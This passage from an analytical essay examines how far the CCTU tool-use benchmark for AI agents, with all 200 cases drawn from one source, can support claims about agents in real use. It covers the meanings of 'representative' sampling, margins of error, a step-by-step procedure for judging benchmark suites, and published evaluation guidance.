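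The experts' files also narrowed Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 from 14.2 points to 7.7, because Grok gained 12.8 points and Claude about half as much. The three agents kept the same overall order, though a different agent came first in three of the eight tasks.

Curated files don't always help. In one task, defending a validation decision, agents scored 13 points lower with the experts' files, even though they found the listed evidence equally often. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had probably left out related records that the agents needed to make sense of that evidence.

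Switching from one expert's files to the other's for the same task changed the pass rate by an average of 6.6 points. Some of that must be variation between runs, because each agent had only two runs with each set and the average ignores the direction of the change. Each agent's four runs with the full set of files could show how large a change to expect when the files stay the same.

WorkWorlds isolates the selection of materials better than any of the other studies, but it covers only eight tasks at one company. Its 8.7 points also can't be used to correct FTRL's scores, because the experts in WorkWorlds could only choose existing files, whereas GPT-4o could see the answers when it wrote FTRL's tools. FTRL's narrow matching can also make a task harder than it would be with a real service, which would lower scores rather than raise them.

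### The missing experiment

None of these studies applies one construction procedure to several independent sources and tests the same models on each. Doing this for CCTU would mean adding constraints in the same way to perhaps five seed datasets, with 200 cases from each. Every model would get the same number of runs and be judged by the same success criteria on every dataset.

The sources must be independent of each other. The 64 SynthAPI apps cover many subjects, but the same model wrote them all, and FTRL and ToolHop share a lead researcher and a similar approach. Better choices would differ in who wrote the requests, where the tools came from and whether the tools change data. AppWorld's hand-built apps and the MCP servers in C-World are candidates. Adapting them would take work, because CCTU's workflow requires the expected result of each look-up, while many other benchmarks check only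 the final state of a database.

Each model should also attempt the original cases, to show how much the added constraints lower its score in each source. If a model lost about 15 points in all five, the conclusion that constraints make tool use harder would carry over even if its scores varied widely between sources.

The results could also show that one source is harder than another for every model, but that the ranking stays the same. A single source would then be enough to compare models, but it would poorly predict their success rates on other sources. If one model beat another on some sources and lost to it on others, the ranking would also depend on the choice of seed dataset.

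The number of sources limits how precisely the experiment could measure such a lead. For K sources,

95% margin = t × (standard deviation of the lead across sources) / √K

where t is a multiplier that is very large when K is small. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the margins would be:

| Sources | t | 95% margin for the average lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | ±45 points |
| 3 | 4.3 | ±12 points |
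| 5 | 2.8 | ±6 points |
| 10 | 2.3 | ±4 points |

Adding one more source to CCTU would therefore help detect large discrepancies, but it would reveal little about how much results typically vary. Five sources would be enough to confirm a 10-point lead, but not a 3-point lead like GPT-5.2's on CCTU.

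## How should a writer judge and describe a small tool-use test suite?

Ye and colleagues write that CCTU's coverage of 28 topic domains enhances "both its representativeness and practical relevance". Whether it makes CCTU more representative depends on what "representative" means, and statisticians have found that people use the word in several incompatible ways.

### What "representative" can mean

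In 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on how people use the term "representative sample". *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) explains the six meanings Kruskal and Mosteller found and looks for them in AI research. The last column below applies each meaning to a combinatorial suite, one designed to cover many combinations of features.

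| Meaning | What it requires | Can a combinatorial suite satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Nothing, since the speaker gives no reasons | There is nothing to satisfy |
| Absence of selective forces | A random draw that favours no kind of task | No, because a designer chooses the source and the factors |
| Miniature | The same proportions as the target population | Only by coincidence, or after reweighting |
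| Typical or ideal case | Cases that are close to average or stand for a group | Not by design, since it deliberately includes unusual combinations |
| Coverage | At least one case from each relevant part of the population | Yes, for the factors and values on the designer's list |
| A specified method | A description of how the author drew the sample | Yes, if the author provides one |

These differences can change a score greatly. At a hypothetical travel company, 90% of requests are simple look-ups, 9% are booking changes and 1% are refund disputes. An agent succeeds on 95% of the look-ups, 60% of the changes and 20% of the disputes. Three people each build a suite of 300 cases to test it.

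| Suite | Look-ups | Changes | Disputes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature | 270 | 27 | 3 | 91% |
| Coverage | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58% |
| Typical case | 300 | 0 | 0 | 95% |

Each suite is representative in one sense. Only the miniature can be used to estimate how often the agent will satisfy the company's customers. But it has just three disputes, so it is nearly useless for testing whether the agent can handle one, and the coverage suite is much better for that.

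CCTU's claim to be representative is based on the range of topics and structures it covers. Readers may well assume that it also matches the proportions found in real use, because they would need that to apply the scores there.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also describe datasets whose authors don't mention representativeness. This omission can become a problem as other people reuse the dataset, because they may start to assume that it represents more than it does. They give ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, as an example of unfounded confidence, because researchers believed that good results on it would mean good results on other image-recognition tasks. Derived benchmarks carry the same risk, since their authors may know little about how someone else chose the original tasks.

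### Four claims and the evidence they need

A single test case can show that a failure exists. If an agent answers in plain text when its instructions require JSON, it can break that rule, however unusual the request. But the case has to be valid. The CCTU question about the European vehicle ban is poor evidence that a model can't look things up, because the tool returned the vote only after the model had entered the answer. Even a valid case doesn't show why the model failed. To attribute the failure to a limit on tool calls, for example, someone would have to run the same question without the limit.

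It takes much more evidence to show that a failure is rare than to show that it happens. If an agent passes 200 out of 200 randomly chosen tasks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to the population the tasks came from.

A claim that one model beats another on a test suite may be about the exact cases in the suite or about new cases like them. In thinking mode, GPT-5.2's perfect solve rate on CCTU was 3.3 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's. For the suite's 200 cases, the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs. The published standard deviations imply a margin of about ±2.9 points, so GPT-5.2 was probably ahead on those cases, though three runs give only a rough estimate. For new cases of the same kind, the margin is wider, and the lead could easily disappear. According to NIST's *New Report*, which announced the agency's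 statistical guidance in February 2026, some pairs of models differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark but not on the wider population of similar questions.

CCTU provides better evidence for a different ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 9.7 points on the solve rate, which counts cases where the model corrected its violations. If the cases are independent, the margin of error on that lead for new cases is ±8.9 points when the two models' results are uncorrelated, and smaller when they tend to fail the same cases. A writer can therefore report with reasonable confidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was better than GPT-5.2 at this kind of task when the models could correct their mistakes.

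The claim that models fail at a given rate in real use needs the most evidence. It requires a defined target population of tasks and either a random sample from it or known weights for every kind of task. The tools also have to behave like the ones people use, and the rules have to be about as numerous and strict as those users impose. CCTU meets none of these conditions, so its scores can't support any claim about how often agents fail in real use.

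### A procedure for judging a suite

The following steps work for any tool-use benchmark, but they are especially useful for derived ones.

1. Trace the provenance to its first source. Many benchmarks come from datasets that are themselves derived, so the search should continue until it reaches real requests, existing records or the people or models that invented the tasks.
2. Count sources, environments, base tasks and variants separately. AgentDojo has 629 security tests, but they come from 97 user tasks and 27 adversarial goals in four environments.
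3. Name the target population precisely enough that someone could take a sample from it. "Tool use" is too vague. "Requests that customers sent to this airline last year" is specific enough.
4. List what is absent. The comparison should be with the target population, because a benchmark's own categories can't reveal a kind of task that its authors never considered. It also helps to separate what is definitely missing from what merely doesn't appear in the published examples.
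5. Find the margin of error that fits the claim. Repeated runs measure uncertainty about the same cases, and the number of independent base tasks determines the uncertainty about new cases like them. Only results from several sources can show how much scores vary between sources.
6. Look for a result from an independent source, with different authors and different tools. A second dataset from the same pipeline doesn't count.

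The order of these steps matters because a writer has to define the target population before identifying which tasks are missing from the suite, and count the base tasks before calculating the margin of error.

Survey researchers think about the third and fourth steps in a similar way. Bit by Bit's *Representation* distinguishes the target population from the sampling frame, which is the list from which researchers choose people. Differences between the two cause *coverage error*. In a derived benchmark, the seed dataset serves as the sampling frame.

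### Applying the procedure to CCTU

CCTU's questions come from FTRL, and people wrote them specially for FTRL. Neither paper describes taking them from a record of users' requests to agents.

The counts are unusually simple.

| Level | Number in CCTU |
|---|---|
| Sources | 1 |
| Environments | Up to 200 small sets of tools, all from one pipeline |
| Base tasks | 200 |
| Variants of each base task | 1 |
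| Test cases | 200 |

CCTU doesn't inflate its size with variants. Its main weakness is that all its cases have the same source.

The CCTU paper doesn't define a target population. Its abstract describes models' limited ability to correct themselves as "a critical bottleneck in the development of robust tool-use agents", which suggests a very broad one. The test cases fit a much narrower population of factual questions that an agent can answer with purpose-built look-up tools while following about seven explicit rules. A writer interested in office assistants should name that population instead and accept that CCTU will match it poorly.

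Unlike an office assistant's work, CCTU has no unreliable services, and no user in the published cases sends a follow-up message. It probably has no tasks that change records either, but confirming this would require searching the released code. CCTU does include rules, but nobody knows whether users impose them nearly as often as it does.

GPT-5.2's perfect solve rate of 18.17% has a margin of about ±5 points for new questions like FTRL's. A margin for tool-use tasks from other sources can't be calculated from CCTU alone.

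The evidence for the last step is only indirect. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* used different material and also found that some pairs of instructions are harder to follow together than separately. This makes it more likely that CCTU's general finding holds elsewhere and models often break rules when they face several at once, but it doesn't support any particular percentage. The evidence that model rankings hold elsewhere is also weak, since the rank correlation between FTRL and τ-bench was only 0.50 across 15 model configurations.

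### Writing the headline and the limitations

A careless writer might summarise the results like this:

> AI agents fail four out of five real-world tasks when they have to follow rules

The evidence supports a narrower headline:

> In a March 2026 test, none of nine AI models answered more than a fifth of 200 questions without breaking a rule or missing information

The new version replaces "AI agents" with nine models at a particular date, because newer models may do much better. It replaces "real-world tasks" with 200 questions, because nobody sampled them from real use. It also specifies what counted as a failure, because the best model completed about a third of the cases when it could correct its violations, and a headline based on that metric would have given a very different impression.

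The abstract of the CCTU paper describes its result well when it reports that no model completed more than 20% of tasks under strict adherence to the rules. Repeating the figure without naming the test overstates the result.

A short limitations statement could accompany any report of CCTU scores:

All 200 questions come from one dataset, FTRL, whose developers wrote the questions and used GPT-4o to build matching tools. The published examples only ask agents to find information, so the scores are not evidence about tasks that change records. The best score without violations of user-imposed rules, 18.17%, has a margin of about ±5 points for new questions of the same kind. Nobody has tested how much it would change with questions from another source. The test does not reproduce how often users impose such rules, so its scores are not failure rates for everyday use.

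Ye and colleagues disclose the single source and the small number of cases, but they follow each admission with reasons to worry less about it. The statement above instead connects each limitation to a conclusion readers shouldn't draw. NIST similarly warned against overinterpreting the early results of a new programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

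### Why a larger suite can be worse

WebShop has 12,251 tasks, about 61 times as many as CCTU's 200. If WebShop's tasks were independent, a success rate near 50% would have a margin of ±0.9 points, compared with ±6.9 for CCTU. But they all take place in one simulated shop, so they may not be independent.

WebShop may be a very good choice for evaluating online shopping. If the target is office work, its margin of ±0.9 points is accurate for only a small part of that work, and nearly everything else belongs on the list of what the suite doesn't cover. The much smaller GDPval would be more informative because it covers a wider range of professional work.

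The best-known example of this mistake is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936, which Zhao (2020) recounts in *Sample representation in the social sciences*. The magazine surveyed more than 10 million Americans before the presidential election and, from 2.4 million replies, predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would get 43% of the vote. He got 62%. The usual formula gives a sample of that size a margin of error of ±0.06 percentage points, so the actual error was about 300 times as large. Researchers still disagree about whether the main problem was the mailing list, which favoured wealthier people, or that most recipients didn't reply, but more replies of the same kind would not have helped in either case.

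### What published guidance asks for

Zhu and colleagues turned their work on task validity and outcome validity into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items on the soundness of the tasks, the scoring and the reporting. They applied it to ten well-known benchmarks and found that eight had design weaknesses their developers did not acknowledge, and that none met every reporting criterion.

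The checklist is very useful for finding invalid cases. It recommends an automatic solver to show that each task is possible, and a trivial agent to show that doing nothing doesn't earn a pass. It also calls for specifying the ability to be measured and estimating how much any unavoidable flaws affect the results. But no item covers where the tasks came from or how many sources they have, so a benchmark set entirely in one simulated shop could satisfy all 43 items. The procedure above has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't check whether the cases are valid. Someone judging a suite should use both.

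Bean and colleagues address the source dataset more directly. They recommend building a representative dataset and acknowledging the limitations of reusing an existing one. They also recommend reporting results on both the old and new versions, which for CCTU would supply the missing comparison with FTRL's original questions.

NIST has published two relevant documents, the first of which is a draft of general practices for automated benchmark tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, describes three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims, state their uncertainty and avoid generalising beyond a benchmark's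 scope. This is good advice, but to follow it with a derived benchmark, evaluators need to know what the benchmark inherited, because its scope depends on its source.

The second document is NIST's statistical guidance, which separates benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. NIST asks evaluators to state which they are estimating and to disclose their assumptions. Evaluators still have to decide whether questions like those in the benchmark resemble the work that matters, and a more precise estimate of generalised accuracy won't answer that.

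In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes completed its first best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026). The network's members come from nine countries and the European Union, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document does not cover how to build evaluations or interpret their results. It also treats tests of agents as out of scope, though many of its practices apply to them. It therefore leaves out most of what a writer needs to judge a suite like CCTU.

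ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a newer NIST draft, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design tests around their own objectives instead of relying on general-purpose ones. Starting with the target population makes sense for anyone able to make new tasks, but most writers have to work with existing benchmarks.

### Is the demand for representativeness empty?

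One could object that it is unfair to criticise CCTU for not representing all tool use, because no benchmark does. No sample can match a population in every respect. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) illustrates this with Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Congress", in which a group tries to create an assembly that represents everyone in the world. Typical cases are just as hard to find. When Robert and Helen Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, for their 1929 study of American life, they wanted a city as representative as possible, but warned that a typical city doesn't strictly exist.

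Balancing a dataset on several characteristics at once is also difficult in practice. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe an attempt to balance the people shown in ImageNet by characteristics such as race and gender. It could balance only one characteristic at a time because combining several left too few pictures in each group. CCTU would face the same problem, since its 200 cases average fewer than two per combination of topic and structure.

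But a sample can be useful without matching its population in every respect. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) points out that a sample can be representative on one parameter and not on another. The sample needs to match the target population on the features that affect the result.

Zhao similarly argues that social scientists should judge a sample by its composition, so that they can identify what is wrong with an imperfect sample and improve it. In one American mental-health survey, for instance, men made up 47.5% of the core sample but 49.1% of the population, so the researchers gave men's answers slightly more weight. The dominant approach in the social sciences treats random selection as the ideal and judges a sample by how researchers drew it. This gives little guidance when random selection isn't feasible, which is most of the time.

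Whether an imbalance matters also depends on what is being studied. Psychologists rely heavily on students from wealthy Western countries as subjects, which is a serious problem for studying anything that varies between cultures but may not be for studying something universal. Similarly, a suite with too many questions about politics could still give a good estimate of how well an agent follows format rules, if the topic doesn't affect that.

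Deciding which features matter is a more serious difficulty. Zhao compares three national mental-health surveys. The American survey adjusted for seven characteristics, including race and education. The German one adjusted for four, including employment, and the Australian one for none. The survey researchers explained very little about their choices. Benchmark authors could be just as arbitrary, so they should list the features they tried to match and give evidence that those features affect scores.

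Some of that evidence already exists for tool use. Agents did worse on long tasks than on short ones in τ^c-Bench. They also did worse in τ³-Bench when the simulated customers behaved differently, and in WorkWorlds when the agents had to find the relevant files themselves. Task length, user behaviour and the amount of searching are therefore better candidates for matching than the number of topics, because nobody has reported how the number of topics affects CCTU's scores.
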